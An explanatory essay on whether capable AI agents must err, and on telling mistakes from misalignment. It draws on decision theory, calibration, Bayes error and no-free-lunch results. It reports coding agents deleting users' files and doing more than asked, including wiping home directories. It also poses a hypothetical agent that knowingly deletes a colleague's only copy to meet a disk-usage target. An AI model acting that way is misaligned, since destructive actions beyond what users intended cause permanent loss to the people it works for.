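# Whether capable agents must make mistakes, and how to tell mistakes from misalignment

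## What counts as an error

Any agent that acts on incomplete knowledge will sometimes do the wrong thing. For AI systems, this raises the mathematical question of how much of that error no design could remove. It also raises the practical question of how to tell a harmful mistake from misalignment, which is harmful behaviour that comes from an agent's own aims or dispositions and goes against its developers' intentions. The practical question belongs to AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. Correcting a mistake requires better information or more care, whereas correcting misalignment requires changing the agent's aims. Answering either question first requires a definition of error.

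In a simple case, a developer whose disk is full tells a coding agent (a program in which a language model reads files and runs commands on her machine) to free some space. The agent deletes a folder named "old_runs", which held the only copy of a colleague's work.

Those facts could have come about in at least three ways. The agent may have found a backup with the right date and size and deleted the folder, and the backup then turned out to be corrupt. In that case the outcome was bad, but the decision was good given the evidence the agent had. Or the agent may have seen the word "old" and deleted the folder without running the one command that would have shown there was no backup. That was a bad decision, and it would have been one even if a copy had turned up by luck. Or the agent may have established that this was the only copy and deleted it anyway, because it was trying to lower the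 disk-usage figure and gave the colleague's work no weight. In that case the aim was bad, though the decision may have served it well.

An error is an output or action that is worse, by a stated standard, than another the agent could have chosen. If an agent checks that a file has a backup and then deletes the file, but the backup turns out to be corrupt, the deletion is an error judged in hindsight but not judged by the information the agent had. Mistakes are a narrower category, covering harmful acts whose harm the agent neither knew of nor intended. The deletion is a mistake in this case, and it would also be one if the agent had skipped the check, but not if the agent had known the file was the only copy.

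Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files from February 2024 to March 2026. Of the reports that showed whether the user could recover, 40% described a permanent loss, total or partial. The most common fault in the model was a "wrong goal" (76 reports), such as deleting files when the user had asked to archive them. In 50 reports the agent understood the task but did more than was asked, and in 27 it misused a tool. For example, one agent tried to delete a file named "~" and wiped the user's home directory, which is what that character stands for. "Wrong goal" here means that the action didn't match the user's intent. The agent could have misread the request or been pursuing a bad aim, so the counts don't show how many of these cases were misalignment.

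A case much like the disk-space one happened in August 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Anthropic's model Claude for a script to clean up temporary files left by other agents. Claude started a new copy of itself to check the script for dangers, and the check deleted his data folder and a week of work.

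The choice of standard matters for alignment because a standard cannot separate good agents from bad if no agent can meet it or if it excuses everything.

### Agents and what they do not know

Formally, an agent is a policy, a rule that chooses an action based on a goal and everything the agent has observed so far. A general agent can handle many different goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) requires that, for every goal with up to some number of steps, the agent's chance of success be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have, where δ is the shortfall the definition allows. If the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time and δ is 0.1, a success rate of 54% is enough. A general agent can therefore fail because it falls short of the best possible agent, within the limit set by δ, or because even the best possible agent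 may fail.

A single δ for all goals is a strong requirement. A follow-up paper, *World Models in Pieces* (2026), observes that general agents do not perform equally well on every task, and ties its guarantees to particular steps in the environment. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent can get from any state of its environment to any other. This standard simplification does not hold in the disk-space case, because no sequence of commands can recover the only copy once the machine has lost it.

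An agent can be uncertain because of chance, missing knowledge or unfinished computation. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) explains the first two with a pair of examples. No information that anyone could realistically get will settle whether a coin will land heads or tails. A person who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means "head" or "tail", but a dictionary would settle it. Uncertainty from chance is called aleatoric, and uncertainty from missing knowledge is called epistemic.

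Unfinished computation is a separate case. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) imagine a computer whose program the observer knows. If the output depends on a coin toss the observer did not see, the observer cannot work it out by thinking, and someone has to look at the coin. If the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, the answer already follows from what the observer knows, but the observer has not had time to derive it. This second kind of uncertainty is usually called logical uncertainty, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs.

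The full-disk example includes all three kinds of uncertainty. Whether the backup drive will fail tonight is, for practical purposes, a matter of chance. If the agent doesn't know whether a backup exists, it is missing knowledge. If it doesn't know which files a complicated deletion command will match, it has unfinished computation, because it can read both the command and the list of files. The "~" that emptied a home directory was probably a case of unfinished computation too.

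The kinds of error are not sharply separated. *It's all in your head* (2026) counts an uncomputed digit of pi as missing knowledge. This is defensible, but it hides a difference in the remedy, since the agent should find the digit by thinking, whereas other missing knowledge requires it to look. What counts as chance also depends on the observer's computing power. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the example of pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short secret number into a long string of digits. Every digit is fixed in advance, yet an observer with limited computing power and no access to the secret cannot tell the string from coin tosses.

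Even researchers who use only the two classic kinds of uncertainty disagree about what they are measuring. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe a learner that has ruled out every possibility except that an event is certain or that it is impossible. One school puts the learner's epistemic uncertainty at the maximum because the two remaining possibilities disagree completely, while another puts it near zero because only two remain.

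It is more useful to ask what would remove the uncertainty. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, argue that calling uncertainty "reducible" means little without naming the resource that would reduce it, such as data, computation or a more expressive model. In one of their experiments, the predictions of very small neural networks stayed too uncertain however much data the networks received. Widening the networks removed this excess uncertainty, which had looked like noise in the world.

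*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is not chance and remains after any amount of further data of the kind the agent will meet in use, yet disappears after one observation of a different kind. For example, an agent unsure whether a folder is backed up could read ten thousand more folder names and learn nothing about that folder, when one look at the backup server would settle the question. Uncertainty can also come from the request. "Free some space" doesn't specify what the developer considers expendable, and Kirchhof and colleagues want agents to treat such gaps as a reason to ask. The source of the uncertainty matters a good deal to an agent that can wait, look or ask, although Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that it may not matter to one that must choose at once.

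### Loss and the two standards

Loss measures how badly an action turned out, given the actual state of the world. Before acting, an agent can only consider expected loss, which is the average loss across the possible states, weighted by their probabilities.

The same action can be an error by one standard and not by the other, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that deleting a folder with a good backup causes no loss, deleting an only copy causes a loss of 1,000, and interrupting the developer to ask causes a loss of 2. If the chance that "old_runs" is an only copy is one in a thousand, deleting it has an expected loss of 1, so deleting is better than asking. If the folder then proves to be the only copy, the agent has lost 1,000 when it could have lost 2. The deletion was an error by hindsight but not by the information available.

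Now suppose the agent can check the backup server first, which adds a loss of 0.1. If it then deletes the folder when there is a copy and asks when there is none, its expected loss is 0.1 + 0.001 × 2 = 0.102, about a tenth of the expected loss of deleting straight away. Deleting without checking is now an error given the information available, even if the backup turns out to be fine. So this standard does not excuse an agent for everything it didn't know, because checking was one of the actions it could have chosen.

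### Why a failed 70% forecast need not be an error

The same distinction applies to forecasts. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* gives the standard definition of calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, about 30% of the events to which she assigns a 30% probability happen, and likewise for every other probability she assigns.

Suppose such a forecaster gives an event 70% and it does not happen. Events she puts at 70% ought to fail three times in ten. If they never failed, 70% would have been the wrong number. One can make this precise by charging her the squared distance between her forecast q and the outcome, which is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. When the true chance is 0.7, her expected loss is

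0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21

and this is smallest at q = 0.7. On the day the event fails she pays 0.49, while a rival who said 40% pays only 0.16. Over many such days the rival averages 0.30 and she averages 0.21. The rival's forecast was better by hindsight, once. No forecast was better by the information available.

A loss is called "strictly proper" if its expected value is lowest only when the forecast equals the true probability. Alamri and colleagues build on the fact that the expected value of any strictly proper loss splits, as it does here, into a penalty for straying from the true probability and a remainder (the 0.21) that stays even when the forecast matches it.

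A single event can't show that a forecast was sound. Someone who said 70% when the evidence supported 20% would have seen the same outcome as someone whose 70% was justified, and we can tell the two apart only from a long record. A forecast can also have the right amount of uncertainty and still be wrong, as when the true probability is 70% and the forecast is 30%. Calibration is also different from skill. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning may be well calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone choose a day for a picnic.

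Still, "I don't know" can be the best available forecast. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) defends Nate Silver's even odds for the 2024 US presidential election by comparing him with bookmakers, who aren't giving up when they offer even odds on evenly matched teams. Similarly, if the coding agent judges each of a thousand folders 99.9% likely to have a backup, it should expect about one of them not to have one.

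### Four claims in "error is unavoidable"

Kirchhof and colleagues, citing earlier proofs, write that wrong outputs from chatbots "can never be fully prevented". Sentences like that can carry any of four claims:

- Every agent errs in some environment.
- Every agent errs in every environment.
- The number of errors grows without limit.
- The rate of errors stays above zero.

If we judge by hindsight, it is easy to show that every agent errs in some environment. Two machines can look identical to an agent until it acts, with the same folder names and the same backup log, even though the backup is good on one and corrupt on the other. Deleting the folder is an error if the backup is corrupt, but leaving it is an error if the backup is good, because the agent could have freed the space safely. Asking first takes time in either case. Oakes (1985) gave a similar argument for calibration. For any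 rule a forecaster follows, one can construct a world in which each forecast causes rain to fall with some different probability, so her forecasts stay miscalibrated however long she continues. Such a world is contrived to defeat her, and showing that every agent errs in some environment doesn't establish how often an agent will err in the environments it actually meets.

Some agents never err in some environments. For example, an agent that deletes whatever it sees makes no errors on a machine where every folder is disposable and has a good backup. The absence of errors in one environment is therefore weak evidence that an agent's policy is good.

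The claims about number and rate are different. Suppose an agent errs only on tasks whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on).

| Tasks done | Errors so far | Errors as a share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

If an agent errs only on tasks whose number is a perfect square, its total number of errors grows without limit, but its error rate falls towards zero. If the rate never drops below 1%, the total must also grow without limit. Such an agent has made at least 10,000 errors by the millionth task, and it keeps making more.

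Learning theory measures this difference as regret, an agent's total loss relative to the best policy it could have followed from the start. A common version, in the textbook *Online Learning* (2019), compares the learner with the best single choice in hindsight. It calls an algorithm "no-regret" if its average regret per round shrinks to zero or below. The label is misleading because total regret can keep growing forever. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) gives typical growth rates over T rounds as √T, as in the table, or the slower log T. The lecture notes *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) include an algorithm that, with n options, has expected regret per round of order at most √((log n)/T), whatever rewards an adversary sets.

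An agent can keep making errors, however, even as its average regret vanishes. Someone who calls "heads" on every toss of a fair coin has almost no regret per round compared with the best single choice, but is wrong half the time. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) also describes a stricter measure, dynamic regret, which compares the learner with the best choice in each round. By that measure, the same person's regret stays at an average of half a point per toss.

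Both measures also hold the sequence of losses fixed, which assumes that a different choice on Monday would not have changed Tuesday's losses. But when the coding agent deletes a folder, it changes what it can do on every later day. A fair comparison would therefore be with a whole policy followed from the start, including one that would have kept the folder.

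## Errors that remain when the odds are known

An agent that knows every relevant probability and can compute without limit will still make choices that turn out to be errors if the same evidence can come from situations that call for different actions. Not knowing the probabilities causes further errors.

A program that monitors a factory's pumps might have only a warning light to go on. When the light is on, the pump is in danger of failing 80% of the time. Even with this figure, the program can't compute which pumps belong to the other 20%. It makes the fewest errors by reporting danger whenever the light is on, and it will still be wrong in 20% of those cases. If it matched the odds instead, reporting danger at random 80% of the time, it would be wrong in 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of them.

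### The Bayes error

For any observation x, the best rule picks the class y (here "danger" or "no danger") that is most probable given x, and it is right with exactly that probability. Averaging over all observations gives the lowest error rate that any rule can reach, called the Bayes error:

Bayes error = 1 − E[max P(y | x)]

Here the maximum is over the classes and E is the average over observations. With two classes, the formula gives the average of the smaller of the two probabilities. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses this form to estimate the error from data.

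Suppose the light is on in 10% of checks, and a pump whose light is off is still in danger 5% of the time. The Bayes error is then 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 6.5%. These count as errors only in hindsight, because each guess was the one most likely to be right given the information available.

### When one error costs more than the other

The Bayes error counts a false alarm and a missed danger as equally bad. If they have different costs, the program should minimise expected loss instead. When the probability of danger is p, raising the alarm has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C_false, and staying silent has an expected loss of p × C_miss. Raising the alarm is therefore better when

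p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If the loss is 99 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, the threshold for raising the alarm is a 1% probability of danger. The program should raise the alarm on every check, because the probability of danger is 5% even with the light off. It will be wrong 87.5% of the time, with an average loss of 0.875 per check. The rule that makes the fewest errors is wrong 6.5% of the time, but its average loss is 4.475, about five times as much.

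*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of this rule and applies it to credit cards. In its example, refusing a fraudulent purchase is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a fraudulent purchase costs the bank the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2% of that amount. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 purchase once the probability of fraud passes about 4%. Most of the purchases it refuses near that threshold will be legitimate, so a high error count can be a sign of a good policy.

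### Fewer misses, more false alarms

People often can't agree on the costs of false alarms and misses, but the two errors still trade off against each other. *The Neyman-Pearson Lemma* (Bell, 2004) identifies the best test for deciding between two hypotheses. The test computes how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other, and compares this ratio with a threshold. No other test with the same false-alarm rate has fewer misses. An agent using this test can reduce its misses only by accepting more false alarms or getting more evidence.

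Suppose an agent must decide from 100 flips whether a coin is fair or lands heads 60% of the time. The best test is to count the heads and call the coin biased if the count is high enough. A false alarm is calling a fair coin biased, and a miss is calling a biased coin fair.

| Heads needed to call the coin biased | False alarms | Misses | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 38% | 4% | 21% |
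| 56 | 14% | 18% | 16% |
| 59 | 4% | 38% | 21% |

Le Cam's inequality shows that no cleverer rule would do much better. In the form that *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) gives, any rule for choosing between two hypotheses has a worst-case error of at least

½ (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two hypotheses. For the coins, the difference is largest for the event "56 or more heads", which has a probability of 82.1% with the biased coin and 13.6% with the fair one. TV is therefore about 0.685, and the bound is about 16%. If the two coins are equally likely beforehand, the bound equals the Bayes error.

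More flips lower the minimum error rate, to about 2% after 400, but it never reaches zero because either coin can produce any sequence of flips. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) states that, in general, every test has some chance of error unless the two hypotheses have essentially no outcomes in common. The minimum also can't fall arbitrarily fast, since an inequality in *Minimax optimal testing by classification* (2023) implies that for these coins it is at least ¼e^(−0.0204n) after n flips.

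Le Cam's bound also applies to an evaluator who must use a record of an agent's behaviour to judge whether the agent is careless or misaligned. If both kinds of agent would produce nearly the same record, no method of analysing the record can reliably distinguish them.

### Declining to answer

An agent that may abstain can avoid some of these errors. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best way to do so. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) sets out a version in which each abstention carries a fixed penalty, and the agent should abstain when the expected loss of its best answer is higher than that penalty.

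If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for abstaining, the agent should answer only when its best answer has a probability of at least 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of two classes with c = 0.2. The agent gives the positive answer if the probability of the positive class is above 80%, gives the negative answer if it is below 20%, and abstains in between. With two classes and c above 0.5, the agent should never abstain, since its best guess is wrong at most half the time. In a test that marks "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, c is 1.

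Suppose the pump program can refer a check to an engineer, which counts as a loss of 0.1, and each kind of error again counts as a loss of 1.

| Policy | Wrong answers | Referred | Average loss per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 6.5% | 0% | 0.065 |
| Refer when the light is on | 4.5% | 10% | 0.055 |
| Always refer | 0% | 100% | 0.100 |

Chow's rule picks the middle policy. The program could avoid wrong answers by referring every check, but that would be the most expensive of the three policies. An agent may therefore give no wrong answers only because it rarely answers.

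The loss from abstaining can be hard to quantify, for instance when errors harm patients and referrals take up doctors' time. Franc and his co-authors therefore consider two alternatives. A developer can cap the error rate among answered cases and have the agent answer as many as possible, or fix the share of cases to answer and minimise the errors among them. They prove that both lead to the same kind of policy as Chow's rule, in which the agent answers the cases with the lowest expected loss and declines the rest.

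### When doing nothing is a choice

Chow's rule requires an option whose loss does not depend on the hidden truth. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets that loss vary with what the agent observes, but not with whether danger is present. A pump can usually wait for an engineer, but a car moving towards a shape in the road keeps moving during any delay, so the loss from waiting depends on whether the shape is a danger.

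Suppose braking for nothing has a loss of 1 and failing to brake for a pedestrian has a loss of 4. The car should brake when the probability of a pedestrian is above 20%, and at exactly 20% braking and driving on both have an expected loss of 0.8. If handing control to a human always had a loss of 0.5, it would be the best choice for probabilities around 20%. But if the human needs a second to react and the car hits the pedestrian in that time, handing over has a loss of 0.5 when the road is clear and 4 when it is not. Its expected loss at 20% is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.2. Handing over is now worse than the better of the other two options at every probability, so the car has no useful way to abstain.

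Uber's engineers faced this trade-off with the test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, they programmed the car to hold back any planned braking for one second so that it would not brake violently for false alarms. During that second it alerted the human operator and handed control to her, which is a safe default only if the operator is ready to take over. She began to brake only after the impact. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone.

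Stopping can do harm as well. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars had to cross intersections with dark traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat such intersections as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that in an earthquake or fire, hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency responders. Requesting confirmation had worked in smaller outages, but it did more harm as more cars did it, and no single car could detect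 from its own intersection how many others were waiting. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could proceed more decisively.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran her over and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over to reach a stopped state called a "minimal risk condition", and it dragged her about 20 feet. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) points out that despite its name, this condition only requires a stable stop, which may not carry the lowest risk. He also notes that several sensors had registered the pedestrian under the car. The car had evidence that it failed to use, so the dragging was not an example of Bayes error.

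### What another measurement can change

One objection is that "irreducible" error is irreducible only for an agent that uses the same information. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes that overlap when the learner measures only one feature, so that even the best rule makes errors in the overlap. When the learner also measures a second feature, the classes separate and the errors disappear, which shows that the apparent randomness came from the choice of what to measure.

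The objection is correct, and the pump example shows how far it goes. Suppose the program gets a camera that judges correctly 90% of the time whether a pump is in danger, and that the camera's errors are unrelated to the light's. When the light is on, there are four possible cases:

| Camera reading | Pump in danger | Pump safe | Best answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 72% | 2% | Danger | 2% |
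| Safe | 8% | 18% | Safe | 8% |

The error rate when the light is on falls from 20% to 10%. More information can never raise the Bayes error, because the agent could ignore it, but it doesn't always lower the error either. A camera that was right only 75% of the time would leave the error rate at 20%, because danger would still be more likely than not even after a "safe" reading, so the program would give the same answer as before.

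*JUCAL* (2026) observes that extra features reduce uncertainty due to chance on average but can increase it for some subgroups. With the better camera, for example, the best answer is wrong 8 times in 26 (31%) when the light is on and the camera reads "safe", compared with 20% before the program had a camera.

The lowest error rate an agent can reach depends on what it can measure. Some uncertainty can be removed only by a different kind of observation, and *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* also calculates how quickly such observations help. In its example, a label is 1 with probability ε or 1 − ε, depending on a hidden fact that is equally likely to be true or false. Observations of the right kind shrink the uncertainty about that fact exponentially fast. If ε is 0.1, the agent's best guess at the label is wrong half the time at first. Once the agent knows the hidden fact,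 its guess is still wrong one time in ten, and only a different kind of measurement could lower that rate.

Estimating the floor for a real task is difficult for the same reason. Ushio and colleagues discuss CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images that researchers use to test image classifiers. An earlier method estimated the floor, also called the Bayes error, from how often people disagreed about each image. The estimate was higher than the error rate of an existing model, so it was wrong, because no model can beat the true floor on average. Ushio and colleagues explain that the original labels came from a process that began with full-size images, whereas the people whose disagreement supplied the estimate saw only the shrunken versions, so their answers were more uncertain than the labels the model had to predict.

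The lowest achievable error rate therefore depends on what information an agent has, and isn't the same for all agents. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) argues that nobody can measure the state of every object in the universe, so any description of a situation leaves something out. That makes some uncertainty practically unavoidable, but even a very uncertain agent can choose correctly every time if every possibility its evidence leaves open calls for the same action. Showing that a particular error was unavoidable requires knowing what evidence the agent had and what further evidence it could have obtained before it had to act.

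## Learning from limited data and the no-free-lunch theorems

The pump program had the correct probability, 80%, that a lit warning light meant danger. An agent that has to learn such probabilities from examples can get them wrong, and it will then make errors that an agent with the correct probabilities would avoid.

Suppose a coding agent has watched its developer sort 500 folders. Every folder with "old" in its name was disposable and also had a backup. The rules "old folders are disposable" and "old folders with a backup are disposable" fit all 500 examples equally well, but only the first implies that "old_runs", which has no backup, is disposable. The examples don't show which rule is right, so the agent's choice must come from its inductive bias, the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well.

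The no-free-lunch theorems show that every learner needs an inductive bias and that no single bias suits every task. This may seem to imply that agents with general abilities must make errors.

### Why every predictor averages 50%

Suppose three folders remain, and each is either disposable (D) or needed (N). There are eight ways to label them, all consistent with the 500 examples. If the agent predicts that all three are disposable, its errors are as follows.

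| True labels | Number of labelings | Wrong predictions in each |
|---|---|---|
| DDD | 1 | 0 |
| DDN, DND, NDD | 3 | 1 |
| DNN, NDN, NND | 3 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Over the eight labelings, the agent makes 24 predictions and gets 12 wrong. Any other set of predictions gives the same total, because changing a prediction only changes which four labelings make it wrong. On average over the eight labelings, an agent that studied the 500 examples does no better than one that ignored them.

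Feedback after each prediction doesn't help either. In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) imagine someone predicting each morning whether breakfast will be tasty, given how it tasted on earlier days. Over three days there are 128 possible methods of prediction and eight possible histories. Every method is right on all three days in exactly one history, wrong on all three in another, and right on one or two days in the other six.

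Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a general version. It concerns errors on inputs outside the training data, with every wrong answer counted equally. For any two learning algorithms, each does better than the other on the same number of possible targets. Over all possible targets, even cross-validation, the standard practice of testing several learning methods on held-back data and keeping the best, does only as well as "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the worst.

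The tie depends on how one measures loss. Wolpert also showed that some algorithms do better than others under squared loss. An agent that is certain of one of a folder's two possible labels has a squared loss of 0.5, averaged over both labels, while an agent that gives each label 50% has a loss of 0.25. So even where learning is impossible, an agent can lower its average loss by expressing its uncertainty.

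Learning is impossible here because the average gives all eight labelings equal weight. Each unseen folder is disposable in exactly half of them, whatever the first 500 folders were like, so weighting them equally amounts to assuming that past folders carry no information about new ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no reason to accept that assumption.

### A hard task for every learner

A different theorem doesn't need the assumption. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, consider any algorithm that learns a yes/no rule from m examples, where m is less than half the number of possible inputs. They prove that there is some distribution of labelled inputs for which:

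- some rule makes no errors at all, and
- with probability at least 1/7, the algorithm's own rule has an error rate of at least 1/8.

Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, gives a computer-checked proof.

The argument resembles the folder example. Suppose there are 2m equally likely inputs, which can be labelled in any way. The training data include at most m of the labels, so at least half the inputs are unseen. For any unseen input, the possible labellings can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only at that input. Both labellings produce the same training data, so the learner gives the same answer for that input, and the answer is wrong for exactly one of them. Averaged over all labellings, the learner is wrong on half the unseen inputs, which is at least a quarter of all inputs.

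At least one labeling must be as bad as the average, so the expected error on that labeling is at least 1/4. An error rate can't exceed 1, so if it reached 1/8 with a probability below 1/7, its expected value would be less than 1/7 + 6/7 × 1/8 = 1/4. The error rate on that labeling must therefore reach 1/8 with a probability of at least 1/7.

The worst-case error rises as the number of possible inputs grows. If there are at least k times as many inputs as examples, the expected error on the hardest task is at least 1/2 − 1/(2k). Fifty yes/no features can describe about 10¹⁵ different folders, so even after a million examples the bound is almost 50%, the error rate of random guessing.

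However, which task is hard depends on the learner. The theorem shows that every learner errs badly in some environment, which is a much weaker claim than that every learner errs badly in the same environment. For any such task, a program that ignored its data and always output the correct rule would make no errors.

*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) shows that such failures aren't isolated. It considers learners that predict each term of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s from the terms before it. If success means making no more errors after some point, every learner succeeds on only countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many. If success only requires the share of errors to fall to zero, every learner succeeds on uncountably many sequences, but these still form a "meagre" set, which is negligibly small in the topological sense. A similar result holds when both the learner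 and the sequence must be computable.

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam constructed a failure directly by making each new digit the opposite of what the learner predicts. If the learner is a computer program, another program can generate this sequence and so predict it perfectly, while the original learner is wrong every time. Belot's results avoid averaging over worlds, but they don't show that the sequences agents encounter resemble the typical ones in his space.

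### How much data a restricted learner needs

These hard tasks exist because the true labels can follow any pattern. If the learner can instead assume that the right rule belongs to a known class, the number of examples it needs depends on that class's Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension.

A class of rules "shatters" a set of inputs if, for every possible labeling of those inputs, some rule in the class produces it. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, the class of rules that delete every folder older than some cutoff has a VC dimension of 1. A suitable cutoff can delete or keep any single folder, but no cutoff deletes the newer of two folders and keeps the older one. Rules that delete folders between a minimum and a maximum age have a VC dimension of 2, and rules that set a minimum and maximum for each of n measurements have a VC dimension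 of 2n.

The earlier proof applies unchanged to any class that shatters 2m inputs, so m examples are not enough to learn such a class reliably. For example, rules that set a lower and an upper limit on each of 50 measurements have a VC dimension of 100. For any learner given 50 examples, there is therefore some task that one of these rules solves perfectly, but on which the learner's error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

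More generally, suppose a learner must achieve an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, on every task that some rule in the class solves perfectly. If the VC dimension is d, then for small ε and δ the learner needs at least

C × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples, where C is a fixed constant. If even the best rule in the class makes errors, and the learner must come within ε of that rule's error rate, the denominator becomes ε². Halving ε then requires about four times as many examples instead of twice as many.

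Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David also give upper bounds of nearly the same form, so a finite VC dimension is enough to guarantee learning. If the VC dimension is infinite, no number of examples is enough for every task. Even a class of rules with only one adjustable quantity can have an infinite VC dimension. One example is the class of rules that label a number by whether a sine wave of adjustable frequency is positive or negative at that point.

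A learner's error therefore has two parts. The "approximation error" is the error rate of the best rule in its class, and it includes the Bayes error. The "estimation error" is the extra error from not finding that rule. A richer class can reduce the approximation error but makes the estimation error harder to control. More examples reduce only the estimation error. If no rule in the coding agent's class takes backups into account, watching the developer sort more folders won't teach the agent to check for them.

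These bounds apply to the worst task in a class. Sterkenburg (2024) notes in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* that real tasks can need far fewer examples. He also acknowledges that the theory seems unable to explain why deep neural networks generalise as well as they do. The bounds therefore limit what anyone can guarantee in advance, but a particular network may do much better than the guarantee.

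### Does it follow that general agents must err?

The no-free-lunch theorems show that no learner succeeds on every task. It follows that a general agent must err only if "general" means succeeding on every task, which is an unusually strong sense of the word. Richens and colleagues define a general agent as one that performs nearly as well as possible on many goals within one environment. Such an agent doesn't have to learn every possible labeling of every possible input. Most of those labelings look random, and an agent could fail at all the random-looking ones and still do everything people ask of it.

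The argument could still hold if real tasks were like the average or worst cases in the theorems, but Wolpert doesn't claim that they are. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he writes that the theorems should in no sense be read as advocating a uniform distribution over problems. In his account, an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the world. Its expected performance is the average of its performance on every possible target, weighted by each target's probability.

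But Wolpert argues that knowing the world is non-uniform doesn't show which algorithm is better, because a non-uniform world could favour anti-cross-validation just as well as cross-validation. Averaged over all possible distributions of problems, the algorithms again perform equally well. He concludes that anyone who relies on an algorithm needs some assumption that connects it to the problems it will face.

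Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that averaging over distributions only repeats the uniformity assumption one level up, where Wolpert must still justify it. They also argue that the theorems misdescribe many standard algorithms by treating them as taking in only data. Many algorithms also need the user to supply a model, such as a class of candidate rules, and it is then reasonable to ask how well the algorithm does relative to that model.

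One of their examples is the method of choosing the rule with the fewest errors on the training data. If the class contains N rules and there are n examples, the expected error of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most

√(ln N / 2n)

With a million rules and 10,000 examples, the difference is at most 2.6 percentage points. By the same mathematics, choosing the rule with the most training errors comes equally close to the worst rule in the class. The guarantee holds for any distribution, provided that the training examples and later cases are drawn independently from it, so in this sense the ordinary method of choosing the rule with the fewest training errors is clearly better.

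Wolpert objects to guarantees of this kind because they hold the target fixed and average over possible datasets, whereas a user has one known dataset and an unknown target. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that their guarantee doesn't show that the model suits the world. Whether it does raises David Hume's problem of induction, which is that any argument from past experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past.

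In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) look for an answer in the structure of real data. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. At most one in 512 strings of a given length can be shortened by ten bits or more, so if real labels were drawn at random from all possible labelings, they would almost certainly be nearly incompressible. But in the paper's experiments, trained neural networks compressed the labels of several image collections and tables to well below their original size.

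They also found that neural networks are biased toward simple patterns. In one experiment, they turned rows of tables about subjects such as airline delays into small images, with one pixel per feature, and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks did well, although the pixels had no meaningful arrangement, and a bias toward simple solutions accounted for almost all of their success. In another, the language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that required longer formulas. Even untrained language models with random settings produced simple sequences more often than chance would.

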